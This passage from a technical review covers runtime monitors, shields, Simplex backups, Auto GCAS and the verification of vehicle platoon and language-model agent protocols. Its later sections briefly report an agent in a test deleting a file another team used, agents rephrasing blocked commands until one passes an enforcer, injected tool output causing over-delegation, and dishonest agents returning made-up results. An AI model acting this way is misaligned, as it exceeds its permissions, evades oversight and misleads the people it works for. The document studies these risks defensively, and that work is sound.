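| 13 × 13 | 55% | 9% | 0 | 2,664 | 41% |
| 15 × 15 | 66% | 2% | 0 | 3,053 | 55% |

The chapter gives two different counts of environments. The introduction gives 150, with ten runs per agent in each, which makes 300 runs for each agent at each grid size. The evaluation gives only ten environments per grid size, which would make 100 runs. The exact convergence rates include 96.33% and 47.67%, which are possible with 300 runs but not with 100.

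The figures for deaths and steps cover only runs that converged. On the largest grid, only six of the 300 unprotected runs (2%) converged, so the last row is weak evidence of how a typical unprotected agent behaves.

The zeros are almost inevitable because water does not move, the simulator gives the monitor perfect information, and the monitor blocks every step into known water. Mallozzi states the assumption of perfect information. If the perception component mistook water for floor, as a sonar network can mistake a pipe for seabed, the agent could enter water without breaking any rule that the monitors could check.

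### How much did the changed rewards contribute?

Every WiseML agent had both the blocking and the changed rewards, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. Separating them would take at least two more groups of agents, one with only the blocking and one with only the changed rewards.

Blocking alone could explain much of the gain. In a large grid, an unprotected agent is likely to fall into water and have to start again long before it reaches the door. An agent kept out of the water keeps exploring until the episode's time runs out. The response rules help more directly, by turning on the light and opening the door for the agent. The agent can reach the goal only if the door is open, although Mallozzi describes the rules as unrelated to its task.

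The penalty for an attempted violation was only 0.1, compared with 10 for a death and 0.005 for each step. Unlike potential-based shaping, a fixed penalty can change which policy is best. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues found some evidence of this in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), where a robot had to visit two regions in a 15 × 9 grid without hitting the walls or a moving opponent. Their enforcer also replaced unsafe actions. The robot learned the best route only when it could propose three ranked actions and received no penalty for the unsafe ones. Otherwise, it learned a worse one.

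Mallozzi used WiseML only during training. If the monitors always opened the door for the agent, it may never have learned to open one itself, so removing them after training could leave it stuck at a closed door as well as unprotected. Alshiekh and colleagues conclude that an enforcer that corrects the agent's choices must stay active after training, because the final policy may still contain unsafe actions.

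### Why one step ahead is not enough

WiseML checks only the next action. This is enough in the grid because the agent can stop at any moment, but a car cannot. From a speed v, with a braking deceleration a, a car needs a distance of

d = v² / 2a

A car travelling at 10 m/s that brakes at 5 m/s² needs 10 metres to stop. Suppose a monitor checks ten times per second whether the car's next action would make it hit a wall. The car covers one metre between checks, so the monitor does not block any action until the wall is about a metre away. If the car brakes then, it still hits the wall at about 9.5 m/s.

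*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) therefore distinguishes two sets of states. The constraint set contains every state in which the car has not hit anything, and the safe set contains only those from which the controller can avoid a collision forever. At 10 m/s and nine metres from the wall, the car is in the constraint set but not in the safe set.

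A reliable monitor has to keep the car in the safe set while allowing for its own delay. If the car can travel another metre before the next check, braking must start at 11 metres.

### Computing a shield

A shield is an enforcer, computed in advance from a model, that permits only actions after which the agent can still stay safe. Computing it means solving a game against the environment, as in reactive synthesis.

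As an example, a cart moves along a short track that ends at a wall. Its state is the number of free cells ahead, from 0 to 9, and its speed, from 0 to 4 cells per step, which makes 50 states. In each step the cart brakes, coasts or accelerates, then moves the number of cells given by its new speed. Braking lowers the speed by one, and accelerating raises it by one up to the maximum. Coasting leaves the speed unchanged or raises it by one, because the track may slope downhill. The cart crashes if its new speed is greater than the number of free cells ahead.

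Start with all 50 states as the set W₀. Then delete every state in which no action is certain to lead to a state still in the set, and repeat until nothing changes:

Wₙ₊₁ = {s in Wₙ : some action leads from s only to states in Wₙ}

| Speed | Free cells deleted in round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Free cells needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | None | None | None | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | None | None | 1 |
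| 3 | 0, 1 | 2 | None | 3 |
| 4 | 0, 1, 2 | 3, 4 | 5 | 6 |

At speed 4, braking still moves the cart three cells, so it crashes at once if it has two free cells or fewer. With three or four free cells, braking leaves the cart at speed 3 with zero or one free cell, and round 1 deleted both of those states. With five free cells, braking leaves it at speed 3 with two free cells, a state that round 2 deleted. A fourth round deletes nothing, and 40 states remain.

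The shield permits an action only if all its possible results are among these 40 states. Suppose the cart has speed 3 and nine free cells. Accelerating would take it to speed 4 with five free cells. A monitor that looks one step ahead would allow this, although the cart would then crash on the third step even under full braking. The shield blocks accelerating. It also blocks coasting, because a downhill slope could have the same effect as accelerating, so the cart can only brake.

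Each remaining state has at least one action that is certain to lead to another remaining state. If the model is right and the cart starts in one of these states, it always has a safe action and never crashes. Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that such a shield interferes as little as possible. It blocks an action only if some environment that fits the model would make a later violation possible.

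The paper's example is a 100-litre water tank. An open valve adds one or two litres per second, up to one litre per second flows out, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. The shield forbids opening the valve above 93 litres, because the tank could gain six litres before the valve may close. When the tank is nearly empty, the shield keeps the valve open until the tank holds at least four litres, because it could lose three litres before the valve may reopen. The game has 602 states, and computing the shield took less than a second.

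A shield can either give the agent a list of permitted actions or correct the agent's choice afterwards. Correcting choices also works with a trained agent that will not be retrained. In both cases, how hard the shield is to compute depends on the model and the safety rule, not on the size of the agent's neural network.

Alshiekh and colleagues showed this with the Atari game *Seaquest*, in which the player steers a submarine. The shield made the submarine surface before its oxygen ran out, and stopped it from surfacing without any rescued divers while it still had enough oxygen. The agent broke neither rule and performed about as well as it did without the shield. The agent's network received only images of the screen, but the shield read the oxygen level, depth and number of divers directly from the simulator, so it had perfect information, as WiseML did.

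### When the brakes can fail

Suppose the cart's brakes no longer always work, and each attempt to brake has a 1% chance of leaving the speed unchanged. The deletion method ignores probabilities, so it has to allow for the possibility that the brakes fail every time. It therefore deletes every state in which the cart is moving, and never allows a stationary cart to set off.

A probabilistic shield instead permits an action if the lowest crash probability that any policy can achieve after it is below a threshold. At speed 1 with d free cells, a braking cart crashes only if the brakes fail d + 1 times in a row, which has a probability of 0.01ᵈ⁺¹. With a threshold of 0.001, the shield lets the cart reach speed 1 with one free cell, where the risk is 0.0001, but not with no free cells, where the risk is 0.01.

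These numbers depend heavily on the assumed failure rate. If the brakes actually fail 5% of the time, the risk with one free cell is 0.0025, which is 25 times the calculated value and above the threshold.

Even a separate risk of only 0.0001 on each trip adds up to a 63% chance of at least one crash in 10,000 trips.

A fixed threshold can leave the agent with no permitted action, for example if the cart is already too close to the wall. The shield can avoid this by permitting any action whose probability of staying safe is at least 95% of the highest available. But this rule is lax when the agent is in little danger. If the best action is safe with a probability of 99.99%, the shield also permits one that is safe with a probability of 96%, which is 400 times as risky.

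Calculating the risks for every state in advance can take a lot of time and memory. *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems* (2020) therefore moves the calculation to runtime.

### A backup that always works

An aircraft has far too many states for a table like the cart's, since its safety depends on its position, speed, orientation and the ground below. The Simplex design needs only one backup manoeuvre that leads to safety. A primary controller, which nobody has to verify fully, flies the aircraft. Before accepting each of its commands, a monitor predicts the resulting state and simulates the backup manoeuvre from there. If the manoeuvre would avoid every danger and end in a state that engineers have shown to be safe, the command goes ahead. Otherwise, the backup takes over immediately.

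The monitor accepts only commands after which the backup would still work, so the backup is always available at the next check. Hobbs and colleagues call this run time assurance. Engineers can replace the primary controller without repeating the safety proof. The backup can even be an unverified neural network, if the monitor checks every path the network suggests and stores the last one that passed. If the network fails to find a new safe path, the aircraft follows the stored one.

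Switching to the backup can be abrupt. Hobbs and colleagues also describe filters that choose the safe command closest to the one the primary controller issued, which makes the intervention smoother but takes more computation.

Their first formula for the Simplex switch has its inequality reversed. As printed, it gives control to the backup controller well inside the safe set and to the unverified controller near the edge. The accompanying text and the later algorithms describe the switch correctly.

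### Pulling up by itself

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, applies the Simplex design to fighter jets, with a human pilot as the primary controller. On the F-16, it predicts the path the aircraft would take if it rolled to wings level and pulled up at 5g. If this path comes too close to the ground on the system's digital map, the system carries out the manoeuvre.

Hobbs and colleagues describe a student F-16 pilot who lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9g over Arizona in May 2016. The aircraft went into a dive and fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while an instructor in another aircraft called on the student to recover. Auto GCAS took over at the third call and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

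Before the system entered service, testers recorded 1,670 automatic recoveries on 103 flights without a failure, according to Air Combat Command, part of the US Air Force. If the recoveries were independent and typical of real emergencies, the failure rate is below about 0.18% per recovery, with 95% confidence. That is good evidence for an emergency system, but far short of the standard for passenger aircraft, which allows a catastrophic failure at most about once in a billion flight hours.

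The US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) helped develop the system. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits it with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. An earlier AFRL count, which included a save in July 2020, was 10 aircraft and 11 pilots. The F-35 has had the system since 2019, and the US Navy is about to install it on its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS*. Israel has also ordered a system for its F-16s that takes over when a crash threatens, according to Maariv's *עסקה בעשרות מיליוני דולרים*.

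These counts exclude cases where the system failed to act or acted unnecessarily. AFRL estimates that the system can prevent 98% of deaths from flying into the ground, which make up 75% of F-16 fatalities. That would be about 74% of all F-16 fatalities. The system does not prevent mid-air collisions, which AFRL says cause about 24% of F-16 losses.

### Do no harm, do not interfere, prevent collisions

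The developers of Auto GCAS ranked preventing collisions third among its requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. The pilot can interrupt a recovery or turn the system off. The system must stay passive during landing and aerial refuelling, at very low speed, and when a component it depends on has failed.

Hobbs and colleagues consider this order crucial to the system's acceptance. One pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary recovery would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. A monitor that intervenes too early can therefore lead to deaths by causing pilots to turn it off, even though each intervention is harmless.

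To find out how late the system should act, researchers in 1995 asked pilots to fly towards the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. Based on the results, the developers decided that a takeover is not a nuisance if less than 1.5 seconds remain before recovery becomes impossible, because an alert pilot would already have acted. For low-level flying, pilots can select a mode with smaller safety margins, which gives less protection.

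### Rules for language-model agents

Engineers can apply the same kind of check to a language model. *DURA-CPS* (Srinivasan, Patapati and colleagues, 2025) uses a fine-tuned 11-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model to steer a simulated car through a junction without traffic lights. The model receives sensor data and a camera image, and chooses manoeuvres such as "wait", "yield" or "accelerate". A separate program predicts whether the manoeuvre will keep the car a minimum distance from other road users. If it predicts that the car will get too close, an emergency brake overrides the model.

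Srinivasan and colleagues chose a weak driver to show that the framework can surround any planner. They ran each of six scenarios 15 times. Two scenarios involved attacks, one with a non-existent obstacle in the model's input and the other with a false path for an oncoming car.

This override gives weaker protection than a verified Simplex backup. Braking is a safe response to a wall, but a car that stops in the middle of a junction may be in the path of crossing traffic. The simulation also counts each decision as taking 100 milliseconds, however long the model takes to compute it. On a real road, a car at 10 m/s would travel 20 metres during a two-second wait for an answer.

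Under the attacks, a distance check that reads the same false data as the language model will brake for an obstacle that does not exist. If the check instead reads the true positions from the simulator, the test gives it better information than a real car would have.

Many language-model agents act through software tools, such as a command line or an email account. An enforcer can check each tool call before it runs, using rules that, much like WiseML's, specify a situation, a condition and a response. In the Gray Swan test where an agent deleted a file that another team was using, an enforcer with a rule against deleting files in use could have blocked the deletion and referred the decision to a person.

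Looking ahead is often easier for these agents than for cars, because they can usually stop without causing harm. If doing nothing is always safe, every state without a violation has a safe action, and checking the next step is enough. But stopping is sometimes unsafe, for example when an agent has taken a hospital's database offline and is halfway through repairing it.

The harder problem is describing the actions. The robot in the grid has five possible actions, while a command line allows an unlimited number. A rule against the delete command does not stop an agent from overwriting a file with an empty one. The designer therefore has to state the rule in terms of effects, such as that the file keeps its contents, and the enforcer has to determine what a command will do before it runs.

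A stricter rule can block a lot of useful work. Suppose 10 of an agent's 1,000 tool calls are harmful, and an enforcer blocks nine of them and 5% of the harmless calls. It then blocks about 50 harmless calls, more than five for every harmful call it blocks.

After a block, WiseML can simply request another action, but a language model may keep rephrasing a harmful command until one version gets through. If each version has an independent 10% chance of passing, at least one of ten will pass about 65% of the time. The enforcer should therefore stop the agent or call a person after repeated blocks.

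### Wrong models and conflicting shields

A shield's guarantee depends on the accuracy of its model. Suppose a car is travelling at 10 m/s and the shield's model sets its braking deceleration at 5 m/s², so the shield starts braking 10 metres from a wall. If the car can brake at only 4 m/s² on a wet road, it needs 12.5 metres to stop and hits the wall at about 4.5 m/s.

In Alshiekh and colleagues' game, the shield wins automatically if the environment does something the model rules out. The shield then has no further obligations, just as a component has none when its contract's assumptions are false. The designer can at least use the mismatch to trigger an alarm, because the shield already compares its observations with the model.

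The simplest remedy is a more pessimistic model. If the shield always uses a braking rate of 4 m/s², it works on the wet road, but it brakes 2.5 metres earlier than necessary on a dry one. To cover ice, where the car might brake at only 1 m/s², it would have to start 50 metres from the wall. The car could instead measure the road's grip and adjust the shield, but safety would then depend on that measurement. *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (2025) addresses a related case, in which the safety requirement changes during operation.

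A system can also end up with no safe action, for example when a gust of wind pushes an aircraft out of its safe set. Hobbs and colleagues recommend a buffer inside the edge of the set and a backup controller that steers the system back if it leaves the buffered region.

Two shields can also conflict even if each always leaves a safe action. Suppose the cart has a wall ahead and another cart close behind. The first shield may permit only braking, while the second forbids it. Hobbs and colleagues describe an aircraft architecture that deals with the most urgent danger first, as a pilot would, so the aircraft may fly into a forbidden zone to avoid the ground. A single system that handles all the dangers together can find better manoeuvres, but it costs more and takes longer to develop.

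For small models, engineers can compute one shield from all the rules at once. Alshiekh and colleagues computed one in two seconds for a 9 × 9 grid, where a robot had to avoid collisions and could not stay on a bomb for more than two steps. If the rules conflict, the procedure deletes the starting state, so the engineers find out before the robot moves. State explosion limits this approach, since two rules that each need 100 states can need 10,000 together.

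## Coordination: model checking a protocol for vehicle platoons

CoGoMo checked goals for a platoon that was already on the road. Chapter 2 of Mallozzi's thesis, first published in 2016, covers how cars form a platoon, choose its leader and split up again. The chapter calls this "on-the-fly" platooning because the cars just happen to share part of a journey.

### Electing a leader

A person drives the leading car. Every car has a safety index, a single number that could reflect its age and size, the driver's experience and the people on board. The car with the highest index should lead. At any time, each car is in one of eight modes:

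| Mode | What the car does |
|---|---|
| Discovering | Looks for cars or platoons with the same goal, such as a shared destination |
| Forming | Starts a platoon with one other car and settles which of them leads |
| Negotiation | Compares its index with that of a platoon's current leader |
| Joining | Tries to enter a platoon, and goes back to Discovering if this takes too long |
| Leading | Accepts new cars, keeps a list of followers and sends them messages |
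| Following | Drives automatically and passes messages on |
| Leaving | Tells the leader and waits for an acknowledgement, if it is a follower |
| Dissolving | Has lost its leader or its last follower, and either leaves or starts looking again |

If a car with index 5 leads a car with index 3 and a car with index 8 arrives, car 5 hands car 3 over to car 8 and becomes a follower itself. When two platoons merge, the leader with the lower index has a limited time to join the other platoon. If a leader leaves, its platoon dissolves.

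Messages such as hazard warnings travel either directly from the leader to every follower or from car to car. In the model, each hop takes a fixed time plus or minus a margin. If a hop takes between 0.8 and 1.2 seconds, a warning passed from car to car can take up to 4.8 seconds to reach the fourth follower.

### Eight properties and 400 scenarios

Mallozzi built one timed automaton in Uppaal with all eight modes and used a copy of it for each car. A script generated 100 scenarios for each number of cars from two to five, with random arrival times, leaving times and safety indices. Uppaal checked eight properties in every scenario, and Mallozzi reports that they held.

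For six of the properties, verification time grew exponentially with the number of cars and varied widely between scenarios with the same number of cars. Property 4 requires that once the car with the highest index starts, it eventually leads, and checking this took up to hundreds of seconds. Property 5 requires only that this car eventually leads, and checking it took less than a second. If every car begins in the Start state and never returns to it, the two properties are equivalent, so checking Property 5 would have been enough.

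Uppaal covers every order of events that a scenario allows, but the scenarios are only a sample. Five cars with distinct indices can arrive in 120 orders and leave in 120 orders, which gives 14,400 combinations. A hundred scenarios cover at most 0.7% of these. A model that let cars arrive and leave at any time would cover them all, but the search would be much larger.

### What the formulas actually require

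Several of the printed formulas are much weaker than their English descriptions:

| Property | English description | What the formula requires |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A leader has the highest index in its platoon | If the car with the highest index leads, it has the highest index |
| 3 | Every follower has a leader | If any car follows, some car leads |
| 6 | All cars eventually leave | At some point, the cars are no longer in the Start state, or all have left |
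| 7 | When a leader leaves, its followers leave too | If a leader is leaving while every car is following, every car is dissolving |

For a scenario in which car 3 has the highest index, Property 1 is

A[] (Vehicle(3).Leading ⇒ ∀i S[3] ≥ S[i])

A[] means "in every reachable state", and S[i] is the index of car i. The indices never change during a run, and the script has already picked car 3 because its index is the highest, so the right-hand side is always true. The formula would hold even if the protocol always elected the worst car. A useful version needs a variable leader[i], which records the car that car i is following:

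A[] ∀i (Vehicle(i).Following ⇒ S[leader[i]] ≥ S[i])

This fails as soon as any car follows one with a lower index.

Property 3 has a problem when there are two platoons. Suppose car 1 leads car 2, and car 3 leads car 4. If car 3 drives off without car 4 noticing, car 4 is driving automatically behind nobody. The formula still holds, because car 1 is leading somewhere else on the road. A stronger version has to refer to the follower's own leader. It also has to allow a short delay, because the news takes time to arrive:

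A[] ∀i (Vehicle(i).Following ∧ ¬Vehicle(leader[i]).Leading ⇒ alone[i] ≤ D)

Here alone[i] is a clock that restarts when car i's leader stops leading, and D is the longest time a car may follow without a leader.

Property 7 is vacuous because its condition requires a car to be leaving and following at the same moment, which cannot happen. Property 6 should be A<> ∀k Vehicle(k).Left, where A<> means "eventually, in every run". The printed version holds even for a platoon that sets off and never breaks up. This may also explain why its verification time grew only linearly, since Uppaal can stop exploring a run as soon as an "eventually" property has come true.

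Property 2, the time limit for messages, does test the protocol, but that limit depends on the size of the platoon. A driver who has to brake for an obstacle has no more time in a long platoon than in a short one, so passing the check does not show that the warning arrives early enough.

### From five cars to any number

Checking the protocol with up to five cars does not prove that it works with six. For example, if the leader's list of followers has only four places, every check with up to five cars passes, but in a platoon of six, the last follower is missing from the list and never receives the message that the platoon is dissolving.

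Krzysztof Apt and Dexter Kozen proved in 1986 that no algorithm can decide, for every protocol, whether it works with any number of participants. But some kinds of protocol have a cutoff, a group size large enough to show every failure that can occur in larger groups. For example, Allen Emerson and Kedar Namjoshi showed in 1995 that if the components in a ring interact only by passing a single token, checking rings of at most five components is enough for several kinds of property.

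One way to establish a cutoff is to show that irrelevant cars can be deleted from a run. A violation of the stronger Property 1 involves only two cars, a follower and its leader. If deleting all the other cars always left a run that the protocol allows, checking two cars would be enough. But the follower may have got its leader through a handover from a third car, and its messages may have travelled through cars in between. The argument also fails if a rule depends on the total number of cars, such as a maximum length.

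This property is easier to prove by induction. It holds at the start because no car is following another. A newcomer becomes a follower only if its index is no higher than the leader's. If its index is higher, it becomes the leader, and its index then exceeds the old leader's and therefore every follower's. Mergers work the same way, and a departure never leaves a car following one with a lower index. The property therefore holds for any number of cars, provided that each comparison and handover happens as a single step. Someone would still have to check that every transition in the Uppaal model follows this description.

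### Checking the code that makes the decisions

Mallozzi verified a model of the protocol, but a car's software may not follow that model. Kamali, Dennis and colleagues checked the decision-making program itself in *Formal verification of autonomous vehicle platooning* (2017). In their tests, the same program drove simulated cars and outdoor rovers.

Their protocol is simpler because the leader is always the same vehicle, with a professional driver. A car that wants to join in the middle sends a request to the leader. The leader tells the car behind the chosen place to open a gap, and sends the joining car an agreement once the gap is open. The joining driver then changes lanes manually, the automatic speed control brings the car closer to the one in front, and the automatic steering takes over.

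The program is written in Gwendolen, a language for programming agents with explicit beliefs, goals and plans. The model checker AJPF executes the program for every sequence of messages and sensor readings that a model of the surroundings allows. It proved, for example, that a car that never believes it has the leader's agreement never starts to change lane.

AJPF cannot handle timing, and it is too slow for a whole platoon. One set of checks on a single agent took about 20 minutes, and some properties took 12 hours. Kamali and colleagues therefore reduced each agent to its inputs and outputs and used Uppaal to check a leader and three other vehicles. They proved that whenever a vehicle has received an agreement, the gap is open. Together with the AJPF result, this means that no vehicle changes lane before there is room for it.

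The AJPF and Uppaal results can be soundly combined. In the AJPF check, the vehicle and the radio have no time limits, so they can do everything the real ones can do and more. Anything AJPF proves about the agent therefore also holds with the time limits. The Uppaal check omits the agent's reasoning, but Kamali and colleagues assume that reasoning takes no time, so leaving it out does not affect the timing. The weakest part of this argument is the agent's automaton in Uppaal, because the researchers built the final version by hand after a program reduced the agent's 1,396 states to 34.

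The printed timings also disagree with the verified property. Opening and closing a gap each take 10 ± 5 seconds, changing lane takes 20 ± 5 and closing up takes 10 ± 5, so a complete join should take between 30 and 70 seconds. The verified property puts it between 50 and 90. The totals would match if each step took between its nominal time and ten seconds more, so the verified model probably used different ranges from the printed ones.

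The Uppaal checks took less than three seconds, mainly because the leader handles only one request at a time. This rule also prevents the dangerous case of one car leaving while another joins right behind it. Kamali and colleagues write that the verification can be extended to a platoon of "arbitrary length" by adding vehicles, but each length needs its own check.

In the researchers' first model of the surroundings, a request from the agent for a lane change was always followed by a report that the car had changed lane. AJPF therefore never tested what happens when a driver fails to change lane, and the program had no plan for it. The researchers only discovered this in simulation.

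In *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, Dennis describes how to catch such mistakes while the system is running, by generating the model of the surroundings and a runtime monitor from the same description. One description states that a driver accelerates only when it is safe and never presses both pedals at once. With these assumptions, checking a cruise-control program took 8 minutes instead of 32. Dennis then removed the program's protection against unsafe acceleration. The program still passed the check under these assumptions, but when the simulated driver accelerated at the wrong moment, the monitor raised a warning.

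Neither of the platoon models discussed so far represents where each car is on the road. In Mallozzi's protocol, a car that arrives at the back with the highest index becomes the leader, although it first has to overtake every other car. *Modular Verification of Vehicle Platooning with Respect to Decisions, Space and Time* (Kamali, Linker and Fisher, 2018) adds reasoning about space, including the stretch of road that each vehicle needs to operate safely.

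### Waiting for each other

Verifying the cars separately and then combining the results can go wrong if their assumptions are circular. Suppose car A guarantees that it will eventually change lane if car B eventually makes room, and car B guarantees that it will eventually make room if car A eventually changes lane. Both guarantees hold even if neither car ever acts, so together they don't prove that car A will change lane or that car B will make room.

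Write a for "A eventually changes lane" and b for "B eventually makes room". The saturated guarantees of the two contracts are a ∨ ¬b and b ∨ ¬a. Their composition guarantees both, which is the same as

(a ∧ b) ∨ (¬a ∧ ¬b)

So either both things happen or neither does. Two cars that wait for each other forever satisfy both contracts.

A rule that Dennis uses for combining modules can lead to the same result. Under this rule, if a module receives an input and its assumption holds, it must eventually produce an output that meets its guarantee. Two modules that receive input only from each other obey the rule even if neither ever starts.

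Circular assumptions are harmless for some safety properties. Suppose A stays in its lane at each step provided that B has stayed in its lane at all earlier steps, and vice versa. At the first step there are no earlier steps, so both stay in their lanes. They therefore also do so at the second step, and so on, so neither can be the first to leave its lane. This argument does not work for liveness properties, which require that something eventually happens, because there is no first step at which such a property is violated.

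A deadline can end the circular wait. In Kamali and colleagues' protocol, the leader waits only a limited time for a car to confirm that it has joined. If the time runs out, the leader has the gap closed and can take the next request.

### Why a tool cannot always design the protocol

Synthesizing a correct protocol for a platoon, instead of checking one that people have written, is harder than synthesizing the patrol robot's controller. The robot's synthesis tool builds a controller that receives every input, whereas each car in a platoon has its own sensors. Amir Pnueli and Roni Rosner proved in 1990 that no algorithm can decide, in general, whether a specification is realizable by several controllers that each see only part of what is going on.

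The proof uses the halting problem, the question of whether a given program ever stops, which no algorithm can answer for every program. Take two components that cannot communicate. Each time the environment sends a component a signal, the component has to print the next snapshot of the program's memory. The specification has these rules:

- Each component's first snapshot shows the program's starting state.
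- If both components print a snapshot with the same number at the same time, the snapshots must be identical.
- If one component is exactly one snapshot ahead, its snapshot must follow from the other's by one step of the program.
- If the signals keep coming, each component eventually prints a snapshot in which the program has stopped.

The environment decides when to signal each component, and neither can observe the other's progress. Each snapshot therefore has to be right in both cases. The second must follow from the starting state, because the other component might be printing its first at that moment. The third must follow from the second, and so on. The components cannot print a false ending, so they can meet the last rule only if the program halts. An algorithm that could decide whether such components exist could solve the halting problem. A single controller that received both signals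 could print a false run and still satisfy the rules, because the signals would show which rule applied.

Engineers can still check an existing protocol for a fixed number of cars despite this result. The result also does not apply if the components can be ranked so that each has all the information the next one has, although synthesis can still take an enormous amount of computation.

Another solution is to add messages. *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts* (Bollig, Függer and Nowak, 2026) does this for groups of language-model agents. The designer writes one workflow for the whole group and assigns each decision to one agent. A tool then derives a separate program for each agent and adds messages in which the deciding agent tells the others its choice. In one example, agent A tosses a coin until it lands tails, and agent B has to take one step per round. B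 cannot see the coin, so A has to send B a message every round.

Bollig and colleagues used the proof checker Lean to prove that the resulting programs never deadlock. The proof covers the exchange of messages but not their content, so an agent can follow the protocol and still send a wrong medical diagnosis.

### False numbers and lost messages

Mallozzi assumes that every car shares its true safety index. The Uppaal model has only one variable for each car's index, so it cannot represent a car that announces a false one. A car that announced an extremely high index would become the leader of every platoon it met. All the properties, including the stronger version of Property 1, would still hold for the announced indices. A certificate could confirm a car's age and size, but it could hardly confirm who is on board on a given day.

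Modelling messages as synchronised steps in Uppaal also leaves out message loss, because the sender and receiver always move together. If each hop loses 1% of messages, a warning that needs four hops fails to reach the last car about 3.9% of the time. Sending everything twice reduces this to about 0.04%, but only if the losses are independent. They are not independent when a lorry is blocking the signal.

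Acknowledgements help, but they cannot make both sides certain, because the sender of the last one does not know whether it arrived. During a handover, the old leader may therefore stop leading before the new one knows to start.

Kamali and colleagues also leave out radio failures because, they argue, a platoon with unreliable communication dissolves. But dissolving a platoon takes coordination too. Without a radio, each car needs a rule it can follow alone, such as opening the gap and alerting the driver when the leader's messages stop. Engineers can test such a rule in Uppaal by adding a transition that discards a message and then checking the stronger version of Property 3.

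### Robots on a shared floor

*Modelling and Model-Checking a ROS2 Multi-Robot System using Timed Rebeca* (Trinh, Sirjani and colleagues, 2025) does represent the positions of its rectangular robots as they cross a shared floor. The model checker searches for collisions, deadlocks and robots that never reach their goals. To keep the number of states finite, the model divides the floor and the robots' movements into steps.

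The robots detect obstacles by laser and can collide if they move on before the next scan. Trinh and colleagues therefore require each action to last more than twice the interval between scans. With ten scans per second, an action must last more than 0.2 seconds.

Repeated simulations with the robots' software confirmed the model checker's predictions, including rare safety problems that ordinary simulation can miss. However, the researchers had adjusted the model until it behaved like the software in selected scenarios, which makes this agreement weaker evidence.

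### Protocols between language-model agents

Language-model agents that work in groups also wait for one another and compete for shared resources. In *TraceFix* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes a coordination protocol, and a model checker searches it for deadlocks and similar faults. If the checker finds a counterexample, the language model uses it to repair the protocol. In one task, seven agents were writing a survey paper, and the coordinating agent finished while another was still revising, which blocked three more. After two repairs, the checker searched 7.7 million states without finding a fault.

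All 48 protocols eventually passed, 30 of them on the first attempt. When agents carried out the tasks, verification reduced the share of runs that got stuck from 31.1% to 14.1%.

Some runs still got stuck because the agents did not always follow the verified protocol. Each agent received its part as text in its prompt. A runtime monitor blocked messages on the wrong channel or with the wrong label, but did not check whether they came at the right point in the protocol. Xia and colleagues suggest that the monitor should also track each agent's current step. *Concordat* (2026) describes a stricter method that enforces the protocol by changing the options the model gets on each turn, much as a shield can give an agent a list of permitted actions.

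Agents from different companies need a public protocol. Two common ones are the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects an agent to tools and data, and Agent2Agent (A2A), which lets agents delegate tasks to one another. In *Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) modeled the specifications of five such protocols and found 35 weaknesses. When they combined the protocols in pairs, 30 of 43 security requirements failed.

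One of these requirements limits delegation. Zheng and Zhang (2026), in *AgentRFC*, an earlier version of this work, write it as

delegation[a][b] ⊆ original_caps[a]

Under the formula, agent a may give agent b only capabilities that a had from the start. A2A has no such limit, so an agent can pass on more than it received. But taken literally, the formula is too strict, because it also forbids an agent to pass on a capability that another agent properly gave it.

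When MCP and A2A work together, a malicious instruction in a tool's output can cause an agent to delegate too much. MCP does not cover delegation and A2A does not cover tool outputs, so neither makes anyone responsible for preventing this. Zheng and colleagues found that none of the protocols assigns responsibility for what happens where two of them connect.

Their models contain only a few agents, sessions and messages, and at most 12 operations. That is enough to show a flaw, because the same few agents can misbehave in the same way within a larger group. But Zheng and colleagues point out that passing these checks does not prove a requirement for systems of unlimited size.

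*A2ABreak* (Lotfi, Rahman et al., 2026) reports 11 weaknesses in A2A, all of which an attacker can exploit without breaking the protocol's rules. One resembles the platoon's problem with false safety indices. Agents describe their own skills and the protocol doesn't check these descriptions, so a dishonest agent can attract confidential tasks and return made-up results. A2A lets agents sign their descriptions, but the paper found that signing doesn't remove the weakness.

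## Assurance across stages: a nuclear inspection robot

Before a robot patrols a nuclear store, engineers might prove that its controller obeys the safety rules and estimate how often a mission will fail. Each result supports a different claim, but the site's operator and regulator must make a single decision about whether the robot may go in. An assurance case links the results to that decision. It is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use.

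Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, propose a framework for keeping such an argument up to date during design, operation and later changes. They implemented only the framework's design stage and demonstrated it on an illustrative scenario, not on a physical robot.

### Four waypoints and three modes

The robot visits four waypoints in a fixed order, measures the radiation at each and sends the readings to a remote station. It must stay out of forbidden zones and end the mission if its battery runs low. A safety wrapper, a small controller between the navigation software and the motors, can block or replace commands:

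| Mode | Starts when | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| Patrol | The mission begins | Drives at full speed and accepts operator commands |
| Caution | Radiation exceeds a first threshold | Continues slowly and ignores operator commands |
| Emergency retrieval | Radiation exceeds a second threshold | Halts and waits for recovery |

The design of the last mode is questionable. The robot halts where it measured critical radiation, so a person recovering it by hand might have to go there. The paper's discussion of regulation calls this mode "immediate withdrawal", but withdrawing is different from halting. A proof that the wrapper always halts the robot does not show that halting is the right response.

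### The logical check

Abeywickrama and colleagues modelled the software in RoboChart, a language that describes robot controllers as state machines. A tool translates the model into CSP, a notation for processes that exchange events, and the model checker FDR4 searches the model's behaviours. The paper gives results only for the wrapper's state machine, which has 209 states. FDR4 confirmed that this machine never deadlocks and is deterministic, meaning that the same events always leave it with the same options.

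The paper lists further requirements, such as visiting the waypoints in order, and gives the specification for one of them. This specification requires the wrapper's next event to be the command for full speed after a green reading, the command for low speed after amber, and the command to stop after red. FDR4 checks that the specification allows every sequence of events the wrapper can produce.

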